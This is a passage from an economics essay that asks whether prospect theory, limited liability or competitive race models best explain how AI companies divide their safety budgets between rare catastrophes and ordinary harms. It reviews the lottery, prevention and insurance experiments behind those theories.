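Limited liability can shift the budget of the company in the first worked example, which has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 60% chance of losing $10 million. If the company owns only $500 million, the catastrophe's expected cost to the owners falls from $10 million to $5 million, which is less than the $6 million for the ordinary incident. The catastrophe's share of the expected loss drops from 62.5% to 45%. A manager with the 1992 estimates would put that share at about 72%, which is far too high by the private benchmark of 45% but closer to the social benchmark of 62.5% than the figure from a colleague who calculates the owners' expected losses correctly.

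### Races that reward cutting corners

Much of the formal work on AI races follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short Oxford report that models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

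A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each of those extra wins is worth s·e, because a rival would otherwise have won and succeeded with probability s. The price is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the price balance when

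s = μ / (e·n)

with a maximum of 1, so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n). More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and therefore less to lose from a risky project.

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. If every team knows the others' capabilities as well, the strongest team always wins, and it takes risks when the second-strongest is close behind. The table applies the formulas to a race with μ = 2 and full enmity.

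| What teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Neither pattern holds everywhere. If ability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because all five are very unlikely to be weak. The danger of teams knowing each other's capabilities depends on the assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises later work which found that revealing capabilities reduces the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners makes winning almost certain.

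### Speed, safety and the number of rivals

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

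There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in a UChicago Harris (2026) article: a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely warn that AI might cause a catastrophe and still build it, without misjudging any probability.

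When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. It also becomes safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, presumably because each has a valuable prize to protect, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Jensen and colleagues find a similar turning point when they vary the price of computing power. Cheaper computing makes a race between two identical labs safer unless safety gets much harder to achieve as performance improves. If computing power is equally productive for safety and performance, the turning point comes where a 1% gain in performance makes a system 1% less safe. A safety budget that grows with a company's revenue is therefore poor evidence that its executives overweight catastrophes.

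An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. It assumes that the least restricted system alone determines the risk, and that the only drawback of restrictions is a weaker product. An extra rival then makes a small increase in power less likely to decide who wins, so each lab has less incentive to loosen its restrictions. With N labs, that incentive is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 0.25 for two labs to 0.16 for five. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, a race between two labs is the most reckless.

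Polborn also finds that all labs end up equally reckless, and that how reckless they are depends only on the lab that most wants to win. A lab that is stricter than its rivals gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer. Under these assumptions, executives who overweight catastrophes would change the outcome only if they ran the lab that most wants to win.

### Why rivals may not wait

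It seems natural that a large enough catastrophe would make everyone slow down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect at all. Two rivals can each deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I, wins a prize V with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each side D. The follower pays nothing and, if the winner takes everything, gets nothing, but it suffers the same disaster:

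Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a lab compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. If I is $10 billion and π is 90%, the prize V must exceed about $11 billion.

Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if the leader's payoff is positive. That requires a prize of about $122 billion when D is $1 trillion, and about $1.1 trillion when D is $10 trillion. Tan calls the range between the prize at which a lab will deploy and the prize at which its payoff turns positive the "suicide region", because a lab in it deploys at an expected loss. A larger catastrophe widens this region but doesn't delay deployment. Players in the race experiment described earlier also didn't respond to a higher maximum risk.

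Overweighting the disaster would not help, since the heavier weight appears in both lines and also cancels. It can make matters worse when a lab believes that it is safer than its rival. The lab then has an extra reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in risk, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is $1 trillion and the lab puts its own risk at 1% and its rival's at 2%, the premium is $10 billion, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment. On the 1992 curve, the difference between 2% and 1% counts as 2.3 percentage points, which raises the premium to about $23 billion, so executives who overweight rare disasters would have more reason to hurry than rational ones.

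Tan calculates that making the leader privately liable for 2D would eliminate the suicide region. In the example, 2D is $2 trillion, so limited liability would undermine the remedy unless someone else guarantees payment.

The argument assumes that the rival will deploy if the lab does not. Tan distinguishes this from a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides have not yet started racing and can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that restraint can also survive during a race. In their model, two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms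 consider no other damage.

When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium in the model. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Two evenly matched firms do better by pacing once the effective hazard exceeds the profit growth they would give up. For example, if profits would grow 30% a year in a race and 15% a year at the pace safety allows, the threshold is a hazard of 15% a year. The size of the risk does matter in this model, because a firm that pauses can expect its rival to pause too. That expectation is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while before releasing it.

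Which model fits better depends on whether AI companies can see and respond to each other's moves. Tan describes the last moment before deployment, when it is too late to respond, while Fudenberg and Koh describe the years before that, when companies set most of their safety budgets. Their result means race theory does not always predict carelessness, so restraint by several companies at once would not show that their executives were overweighting the risk.

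### How much of the problem is competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two pressures separately. The first is the contest for a commercial prize. The second is that each lab gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only its share of the added danger, which is a third if there are three labs. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A shared limit on computing power for capability research would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

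Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to go that fast. The model is therefore not evidence that labs will race at that speed. Its contribution is to break down the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit. Removing the contest alone would close more than 90% of that gap, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead.

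The order matters because, to a lab that counts only a third of the danger, every private reason for speed looks three times as strong. On average over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% scenario and 44% in the 25% scenario. Those figures imply that, in the 25% scenario, making each lab count the whole danger would close about 81% of the gap even if the contest continued.

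If executives gave the added danger three times its true weight, the effect would be the same. But CPT doesn't predict such overweighting at probabilities this high. The slope of the 1992 curve at 25% is about 0.7, so executives would underreact to extra danger there. More safety spending without a limit on speed would also fall well short. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the 75% risk would fall only to 53.6%.

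### Probability weighting inside a race

None of these race models includes probability weighting. The toy model below adds it to a simple race, as an illustration rather than an estimate. It resembles one version of Jensen and colleagues' model, in which a lab's chance of winning is proportional to its performance and only the winner can cause a disaster.

Two labs each put a share x of their resources into speed and the rest into safety. A lab's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, and the winner causes a disaster with probability x. The prize is V, and each lab counts a disaster as a loss of D, whoever causes it. The first lab's expected payoff is

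V·x₁(1 − x₁)/(x₁ + x₂) − D·(x₁² + x₂²)/(x₁ + x₂)

When the two labs are equally fast, a little more speed gains a lab (1 − x)V/(4x) through a better chance of winning, and costs it (V + D)/2 through a greater chance of disaster. The two are equal when

x = V / (3V + 2D)

If V and D are both 1, each lab puts 20% of its resources into speed, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. The share would be 25% with three labs and 29% with five. A lab with no rival would choose a share close to zero, because speed in this model is useful only for winning.

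Now suppose both labs overweight the probability of disaster by a constant factor k. The equilibrium becomes

x = V / (k(3V + 2D))

With k = 2 the share falls to 0.10. Each lab is now too cautious by its private benchmark, since a lab with accurate beliefs facing a rival at 0.10 would choose about 0.155. Yet the bias raises each lab's true expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.35, because their shared mistake partly replaces the agreement they could not reach.

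Under the social benchmark, each lab counts the full cost of a disaster. If that cost is 10, the share would be 0.043 without any overweighting. At 0.10, each lab spends more on safety than its private benchmark recommends but less than the social one does. A common rule would push the share below 0.043, so the true social shortfall is larger.

The bias has some effect even if only one lab has it. With k = 2, that lab chooses 0.12, its rival slows from 0.20 to 0.17, and the chance of disaster falls to about 15%. The biased lab wins less often, but its true expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22 because the rival has become safer. This fits the view of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a firm can gain from a credible commitment to caution. Gan is less optimistic, because rivals slow only part of the way when one lab holds back, and their response depends on how the prize is divided.

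A constant factor of 2 is generous to the hypothesis about AI companies, because the slope of the 1992 curve reaches 2 only when the risk is as low as about 2%. If the labs applied the actual curve to the winner's chance of causing a disaster, the race in the main example would become more dangerous. The share would rise from 0.20 to about 0.25, because the labs would undervalue each reduction in a risk that large. The same curve would make a much safer race even safer. Where D is 24 and labs with accurate beliefs would choose 0.020, the share would fall to about 0.006.

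### How the same theory can increase risk-taking

The toy model treats coming second as neutral, but executives who expect to lead their industry may see it as a loss. Loss aversion then works against safety. When losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, each lab puts a 0.13 share into speed if only the disaster feels like a loss, and 0.33 if coming second feels like an equally large loss. Armstrong and colleagues get a similar effect from enmity, without assuming any psychological bias.

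Diminishing sensitivity adds to the danger when a lab is already behind. Suppose its executives expect to lose $10 billion by coming second, but could instead take a gamble with an even chance of losing nothing or losing $20 billion. The expected loss is the same, but with the 1992 estimates the gamble feels like a sure loss of only about $8.2 billion, so they would take it.

A small chance of winning can also look too attractive. On the 1992 curve for gains, a start-up's 5% chance of winning the race has a weight of about 13%, which could persuade its founders to enter when it isn't worth it. CPT could therefore bring too many labs into the race. Evenly matched leaders, however, would undervalue an improvement in their chance of winning. A rise from 40% to 45% counts as only 2.5 percentage points, so they would have less reason to race hard and cut corners.

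### Where the predictions differ

The size of a safety budget is not enough to show which explanation is right. A small budget is consistent with limited liability and most race models, but also with an executive who treats second place as a loss. Cumulative prospect theory could explain a large budget, but so could a race dangerous enough that rivals slow down.

A willingness to pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount is more distinctive of prospect theory, because neither expected value nor competition gives a lab a reason to pay the extra. This preference can be tested only with catastrophes that a lab could cause alone, because no lab can eliminate a risk that its rivals also create.

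How a lab divides its safety budget between rare and ordinary harms should also help distinguish CPT from these models. A shared catastrophe harms a lab whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out when the lab compares the two. A lawsuit doesn't cancel out, because it falls on the lab that caused it. Competition and limited liability should therefore both shift the budget towards ordinary harms, while CPT should shift it towards catastrophes that executives consider very unlikely.

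| | Expected value, counting the company's own losses | Race models | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated size of the risk | Spending rises with the risk and may be zero when the risk is tiny | From no response (Tan) to a switch from racing to pacing at high risk (Fudenberg and Koh) | Strong response to a rise from zero to 1%, weak response to a rise from 10% to 20% |
| Eliminating or reducing a risk | Equal cuts have equal value | Equal cuts have equal value, less the speed each one costs | Elimination is worth extra |
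| Rivals | No response unless rivals change the company's own expected losses | Usually less safety when rivals speed up, and more when they credibly slow down | No response from probability weighting alone, but more risk-taking if second place feels like a loss |
| Rare and ordinary harms | In proportion to the losses the company would bear, which favours ordinary harms if bankruptcy caps the catastrophe | Favours ordinary harms, which fall on one lab | Favours catastrophes if they are very unlikely and the worst outcome |

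## The lottery experiments and the disputes over them

The prediction that managers favour spending against very unlikely catastrophes comes from the shape of CPT's weighting curve, which researchers estimated from choices involving small amounts of money. They still disagree about whether people give an outcome extra weight because it is the worst, and whether the curve reflects an attitude to risk or only mistakes in difficult calculations. Both questions matter for AI companies.

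### The 1992 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Stanford and Berkeley with no special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25, so the wins and losses were hypothetical. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, beside a list of seven sure amounts, and the student marked each amount as better or worse than the gamble. A second, finer list narrowed the range between the amounts marked better and those marked worse. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint of that range as the student's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that seemed equal in value to the gamble.

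The main tasks were 28 gambles over gains and the same 28 over losses. The largest amount was $400, and the probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. The table shows the median answers for four of the gambles.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 gain | $14 gain |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 gain | $78 gain |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | $5 loss | $8 loss |
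| 95% chance of losing $100 | $95 loss | $84 loss |

Economists call this the fourfold pattern. People take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts. Only the third row, an unlikely loss, resembles a catastrophe, and there the median student would pay $8 to escape an expected loss of $5.

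These experiments differ greatly from an AI company's risks. The larger of the two 1% loss gambles mentioned earlier risked $400, while the 1% catastrophe in the worked example would cost $1 billion. Applying the 1992 curves to that catastrophe assumes that people treat a loss 2.5 million times as large the same way. The students also knew the exact odds and could not change them.

Higher stakes don't clearly strengthen the evidence for CPT. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 100 choices each to 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students, and paid them for one choice picked at random. The MBA students could end up with as much as $750. Losses came out of money the experimenters had provided, and most participants subtracted the loss and judged what they would have left, which CPT assumes people don't do. The best-fitting model kept the weighting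 of ranked outcomes but dropped the reference point, although CPT did better when participants had earned the money they could lose.

An executive who thought like those participants would judge a safeguard by the company's final financial position. Diminishing sensitivity to losses, which made partial safeguards look like poor value in the earlier calculations, would then matter much less, but the executive would still overweight small probabilities.

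### Pooling later experiments

The recent pooled estimates used in those calculations come from *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries.

On average, people's sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. The elevation of the probability weighting curve, which captures general optimism or pessimism, averaged 0.98, close to the neutral value of 1. The curvature of the value function for losses averaged 0.29, which corresponds to the exponent of 0.71 in the earlier tables. These averages support the basic shapes in the 1992 paper, though the value function for losses is more curved than in that paper.

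The averages are precise, but individual studies vary widely. Imai and colleagues calculate a 99.2% probability that a new study would find a sensitivity below 1, so the direction of the distortion is fairly certain, but its size is much less certain. Differences in location, participants and method together account for only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, a new study could easily find a sensitivity of 0.5 or 0.9. A 1% risk would carry a weight of about 9% at a sensitivity of 0.5 and about 1.5% at 0.9.

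The uncertainty is worse for the very small probabilities that matter most here. Experimenters rarely test extreme probabilities, so researchers can't use the data to choose between formulas that give different weights to them. With the pooled averages, the formula used earlier gives a 10% risk a weight of 18%, and a popular alternative by Drazen Prelec gives it 17%. For a risk of one in ten thousand, the weights are 0.19% and 0.99%. A company that used Prelec's formula to predict its managers' choices would therefore expect them to give the same remote catastrophe about five times as much weight.

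The way researchers ask the question predicts the answers better than any other single factor. Compared with simple choices between two options, lists of sure amounts tend to produce a higher curve and less sensitivity to probability. Lists in which the probability changes from row to row produce more sensitivity, and in a fair share of those studies people even overreact to changes in probability. A manager who compares safeguards that would leave a 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% risk faces a choice more like the second kind of list, so the 1992 method may exaggerate the distortion in prevention decisions. CPT predicts no difference between methods, but Imai and colleagues warn that other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

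The participants also differ from the people who set AI companies' budgets. About 80% of the estimates come from university populations, and only 11 of the 812 come from businesspeople.

### Does an outcome's rank matter?

Most of these studies can't show whether people weight outcomes by rank. More than 80% of their tasks used lotteries with only two outcomes, for which theories with and without rank dependence can make the same predictions.

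*On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020), a later version of the paper mentioned at the start, uses lotteries with three outcomes. In one, a participant has a 40% chance of winning X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. The experimenters raise the $24 to $29 and find how far they can lower the $18 before the participant prefers the original lottery. The size of that reduction shows how much weight the participant gives the $24 relative to the $18.

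They then change X. The $24 is the middle prize when X is $34 and the best prize when X is $21. Its probability is the same in both cases, but CPT gives the $24 more weight when it is the best prize. On standard estimates, the acceptable reduction in the $18 should fall by 22% to 46% when X rises above $24, but in the experiment it changed by no more than 3%.

A nearly straight weighting curve would also explain this, because rank matters only if the curve bends. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed. The curve was about 19% flatter between probabilities of 40% and 70% than between 70% and 90%. People did distort probabilities, but the distortion did not seem to depend on rank.

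Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the experiment had captured heuristics, or mental shortcuts, rather than preferences. Wakker, one of the coauthors, developed the argument in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (2023). He objects that participants made too many choices over differences of only a few dollars, which gave them little reason to think carefully. Participants could also ignore X because it was the same in both lotteries, which would hide any effect of rank. Bernheim and Sprenger had run a second experiment without a shared prize and again found no effect, but Wakker considers its tasks even more complicated. He prefers a 2007 experiment he ran with two colleagues, which used differences of at least €20 and mostly supported rank dependence, though it also found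 some violations.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, had meanwhile tested several of these objections with almost 700 new participants. They showed the lotteries visually, let people practise drawing from them, and in most conditions replaced hundreds of small choices with nine decisions. Some prizes were 16 times as large as before, and some tasks had no prize in common. After they adjusted for scale, the average acceptable reduction was $4.34 when the prize in question was the best and $4.39 when it was in the middle.

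The seven new conditions did not persuade Wakker. In three of them, the prizes were larger but the amount added to one prize was still only $5, which he considers too little to make people choose carefully. Only one condition combined a larger addition with real payments, and it paid one participant in 20. He sees a possible sign of rank dependence in that condition, where the shift was about 15%. But the prize gained weight when it moved from best to middle, which is the opposite direction from the one CPT predicts. Wakker cites earlier studies that found shifts in this direction, and he calls such shifts a more serious problem for the theory than no effect.

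The case against rank dependence is stronger than its critics acknowledge, at least for the lotteries tested. But those lotteries all offered gains, and no outcome had a probability below 10%, so rank could still matter for a 1% chance of ruin. Wakker (2022) also argues, in an online appendix, that the main experiment tested for rank dependence where earlier research had found it to be weak.

### What would change if rank did not matter

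If Bernheim and Sprenger are right, managers give extra weight to rare events whether or not they are extreme. In the earlier example, swapping the costs of the two incidents reduced the weight of the 1% event from 4.0% to about 0.7%, because that event was no longer the worst outcome. Without rank dependence, its weight would stay at 4.0%. The part of the hypothesis that contrasts extreme outcomes with middling ones would then be wrong, and managers would give a rare incident of middling severity too much weight instead of too little.

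The comparison between a rare catastrophe and a frequent harm still holds. The catastrophe's weight remains 4.0%. The ordinary incident, which has a 60% probability, has a weight of about 52% when managers consider it separately, compared with 48.5% under CPT. Both weights are below 60% because the curve underweights likely events whatever their rank.

Dropping rank dependence also brings back the flaw that CPT was meant to repair. If a safety team divides a 1% risk of catastrophe into ten separate routes, each with a probability of 0.1%, the ten weights on the 1992 curve add up to 8.4%, more than twice the weight of the undivided risk. A longer list of routes would then justify a larger budget even if the total risk were the same.

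It is unclear whether people behave this way. When Bernheim and Sprenger split one prize into two slightly different ones, participants valued the lottery less, the opposite of what separate weighting predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complicated lotteries. Wakker's review of work on gains found nine papers in which people mostly preferred the version with more outcomes, three in which they mostly preferred the one with fewer, and five in which the two preferences were about equally common.

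Wakker also gives an example that makes weighting without ranks look untenable as a general theory. In it, a lottery has a 1% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying each of 99 other prizes, all worth just over $1. If people weighted each prize separately using the 1992 curve and added up the results, they would value the lottery at $6.90, more than six times the best prize. An AI company faces far more possible outcomes than the three in Bernheim and Sprenger's lotteries, so their alternative cannot simply replace CPT in a calculation of the company's whole budget.

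### Lotteries without risk

The fourfold pattern might not be about risk at all. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. The lottery version pays the contents of one box chosen at random, and the "mirror" version pays the average of all 100. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror always pays $2.50.

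Any other valuation of that mirror is a mistake, because the mirror involves no risk. Yet on average participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, about as strongly as they did with lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their expected value. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting comes from the difficulty of combining many numbers into one value.

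Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. About 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no comprehension errors, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

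Answers from confused participants can look like the fourfold pattern. The correct value of the $2.50 mirror is near the bottom of a scale that runs up to $25, so someone who answers at random will usually value it too highly. The same person will usually value a 90% mirror too low. This problem could also affect older lottery experiments, and Simonsohn and Oprea agree that experimenters have paid too little attention to it. Valuations of a 1% risk are especially prone to this error, because there is much more room to overvalue the risk than to undervalue it.

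Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach people the task, and that errors fell sharply as participants were corrected. He also objects to the use of medians. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of mirrors showed the pattern, and about three-quarters of the deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. The link between people's errors on mirrors and lotteries also remained.

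The direction of the errors is weak evidence, since random answers would tend to err in the same direction. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a July 2025 revision of the critique, in which the four critics argue that noisy answers can also create the link between mirrors and lotteries. Oprea's remaining advantage is that some people who passed every check still made mistakes with mirrors.

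The largest follow-up, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics. It reports experiments with more than 4,000 participants on people's reluctance to take small risks and on the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a larger, likely one but switch when both become proportionally less likely. Probability weighting is a standard explanation of that switch. When participants understood which tasks involved risk, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks and shrank sharply in the riskless ones. Bernheim and Sprenger, whose earlier work undermined rank dependence, thus found evidence that confusion does not fully explain people's unusual treatment of risk.

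That doesn't establish that people overweight small probabilities. Simonsohn describes another experiment by Wu in which people chose between options instead of naming a value. They took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, as prospect theory predicts, but only about half chose the lottery with a 10% chance of winning. People can respond too little to differences in probability without overweighting small probabilities.

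In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that similar patterns can appear without risk, but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, which also affect judgements of brightness or temperature, and regarded the resulting choices as irrational. On this view, complexity helps explain probability weighting and is not an alternative to it.

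### Staff with risk models

These readings lead to different predictions about a company whose trained staff use software to estimate expected losses. If Oprea is right, most of the distortion comes from a calculation that people find hard and software does easily, so a budget based on the software's results should show little distortion unless executives overrule those results by intuition.

His explanation also weakens the hypothesis for companies that don't do the calculation. Suppose a chatbot's errors are certain to cost one in ten customers $25 each. The average cost per customer is $2.50, as in the mirror with ten full boxes, and people would tend to overestimate it. An everyday harm that affects a small share of customers could therefore get the same extra weight as an unlikely event, and the bias would no longer consistently favour catastrophes.

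If Banki and his co-authors are right, even the participants most likely to understand the task weighted probabilities when they faced a lottery. An executive who hears of a 1% chance of losing $1 billion might therefore overvalue eliminating that risk, however well the risk team has done its work. The same participants usually valued sure payments correctly, so a report that gives the expected loss as a single figure, $10 million, might reduce the distortion. The distortion could still return if the executive thinks about the gamble behind the figure.

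In an appendix, Wakker points to earlier work that uses prospect theory to remove distortions from people's stated preferences and recover what they would want without them. A company could likewise adjust what its managers say they would pay for a safeguard before it sets the budget. But Imai and colleagues found wide variation, so the company would struggle to decide how much to adjust without testing the managers themselves.

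Training and software also can't supply a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone has to estimate it, and if the right answer is 0.1%, the estimate can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues found that checks of people's understanding missed a substantial share of the plainly inferior choices in riskless tasks, so staff who understand every number in a risk model can still choose the wrong safeguard.

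## Experiments and market data on insurance and prevention

Lottery experiments measure how much people value a gamble, but an executive setting a safety budget must decide how much to pay to make a loss less likely. Researchers have asked students and, in one case, chief executives to make versions of that decision. Insurers' records also show how much households pay to insure against losses.

### Chief executives and losing lotteries

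The participants most like the head of an AI company are 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills. List and Mason (2009), in *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, recruited them at an industry conference and compared them with 101 students. Each executive first earned at least $100 in unrelated experiments, to make the losses feel real. They then chose one lottery from each of 40 pairs. In these lotteries they could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and the chance of losing $80 ranged from 1% to 20%. The students faced losses a tenth as large. Everyone in the room then played the lottery they had picked from one of the pairs, drawn at random.

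Neither group chose as expected utility theory predicts. List and Mason fitted a smooth curve to the choices and used it to estimate how much a typical executive would pay to make the $80 loss less likely and the $30 loss correspondingly more likely. The table compares these amounts with the fall in expected loss and with CPT's predictions for the same lotteries, using the 1992 parameter estimates.

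| Chance of losing $80 | Fall in expected loss | Estimated willingness to pay | CPT prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | $2.50 | $1.70 | $2.06 |
| From 5% to 2.5% | $1.25 | $1.35 | $1.37 |
| From 10% to zero | $5.00 | $3.53 | $6.53 |
| From 5% to zero | $2.50 | $2.69 | $4.21 |

The 2009 paper values the last change at $5, but removing a 5% chance of losing an extra $50 is worth $2.50 in expected value. It also gives the same dollar figures for the students, which makes little sense because their losses were a tenth the size of the executives'. The estimates are therefore best read as applying only to the executives.

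List and Mason conclude that cost-benefit analysis substantially understates what people would pay to reduce the risk of rare, large losses, and they repeat this in the journal version, *Are CEOs expected utility maximizers?* (List and Mason, 2011). Their estimates support this conclusion only for the lower starting risk. The executives would pay about 8% more than the fall in their expected loss when the chance of the worst loss started at 5%, but about 30% less when it started at 10%.

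CPT predicts quite well what the executives would pay for the two partial reductions in risk, including the switch from paying too little to paying too much. It greatly overpredicts what they would pay to remove the risk entirely, but this error may come from the estimates. In the lotteries that List and Mason describe, the chance of the worst loss never fell below 1%, so they had to extend their curve to zero, and a smooth curve cannot show a jump in value at certainty.

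The executives were generally more willing than the students to accept a small increase in the chance of the worst loss, but more cautious when the middle loss was unlikely and the result would probably be one of the two extremes. Running a business had evidently not taught them to choose by expected value. However, they were risking $80 of their own money, while an AI company's executives mostly risk the company's money.

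### Paying to make a loss less likely

Masuda and Lee (2018), in *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which people made too little preventive effort. Their 119 participants, at universities in Osaka and Seoul, could each spend up to 300 units to avoid losing 800. Someone who spent e units had a 200/(200 + e) chance of the loss, so the loss was certain if they spent nothing, and spending 200, the best amount for a risk-neutral person, cut the chance to 50%.

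Participants spent 182.8 units on average when the loss would come a week later and 180.5 when it would come the same day. Both figures are below 200, though the shortfall for the week-later loss was only marginally significant. Probability weighting is one possible reason, since a 50% risk lies on the flat part of the weighting curve. But a participant who followed the 1992 curve, with no diminishing sensitivity, would have spent only about 127, a much larger shortfall.

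Masuda and Lee acknowledge that their experiment could not test the role of probability weighting, but its results pose a problem for the main alternative, expected utility theory. Under that theory, prudent people, who particularly dislike very bad outcomes, should spend more than 200 when the loss comes later and less than 200 when it comes immediately. Nearly all the participants made mostly prudent choices in a separate task, yet the timing of the loss made no significant difference to their spending, and the more prudent participants spent less in both cases.

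A 50% risk is much higher than the risk of a rare catastrophe. Shafran (2011) came closer in *Self-protection against repeated low probability risks*, which compared rare and common losses directly. He gave 58 students $30 each. About half of them faced a 2% chance of losing $3, which they could reduce to 1%. The others faced a 40% chance of losing 15 cents, which they could reduce to 20%. In both groups, protection cut the expected loss by 3 cents and cost some participants 2 cents and others 3 cents.

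When participants made the choice once, 32% bought protection against the rare loss and 67% against the common one, the opposite of what the hypothesis about AI companies predicts. Shafran considers the result consistent with prospect theory, because diminishing sensitivity to the large loss could outweigh the extra weight on its small probability. With the usual estimates, however, that effect is too weak. Someone whose preferences fit the 1992 estimates would pay up to about 4.2 cents for protection against the rare loss and 1.7 cents against the common one. With the recent pooled estimates, the figures are 1.6 and 1.4 cents. Under either set of estimates, protection against the rare loss should have been at least as popular.

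The amounts were tiny, and participants may not have thought hard about them. Before they had any experience of the losses, 54% bought protection at 2 cents and 50% at 3 cents, so raising the price by half had almost no effect. Shafran compares this with an earthquake experiment by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, in which participants did not know exactly how well a protective measure worked. They invested too little when it was effective and too much when it was not.

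Shafran then had everyone make the choice 100 times, telling them after each round whether they had suffered a loss. Among those who faced the rare loss and could buy protection for 3 cents, the rate of protection fell from 36% to 14%. They rarely changed their choice until a loss occurred, after which the chance of a switch rose from about 6% to 25%. An AI company constantly gets this kind of feedback about everyday harms but may never get it about a catastrophe.

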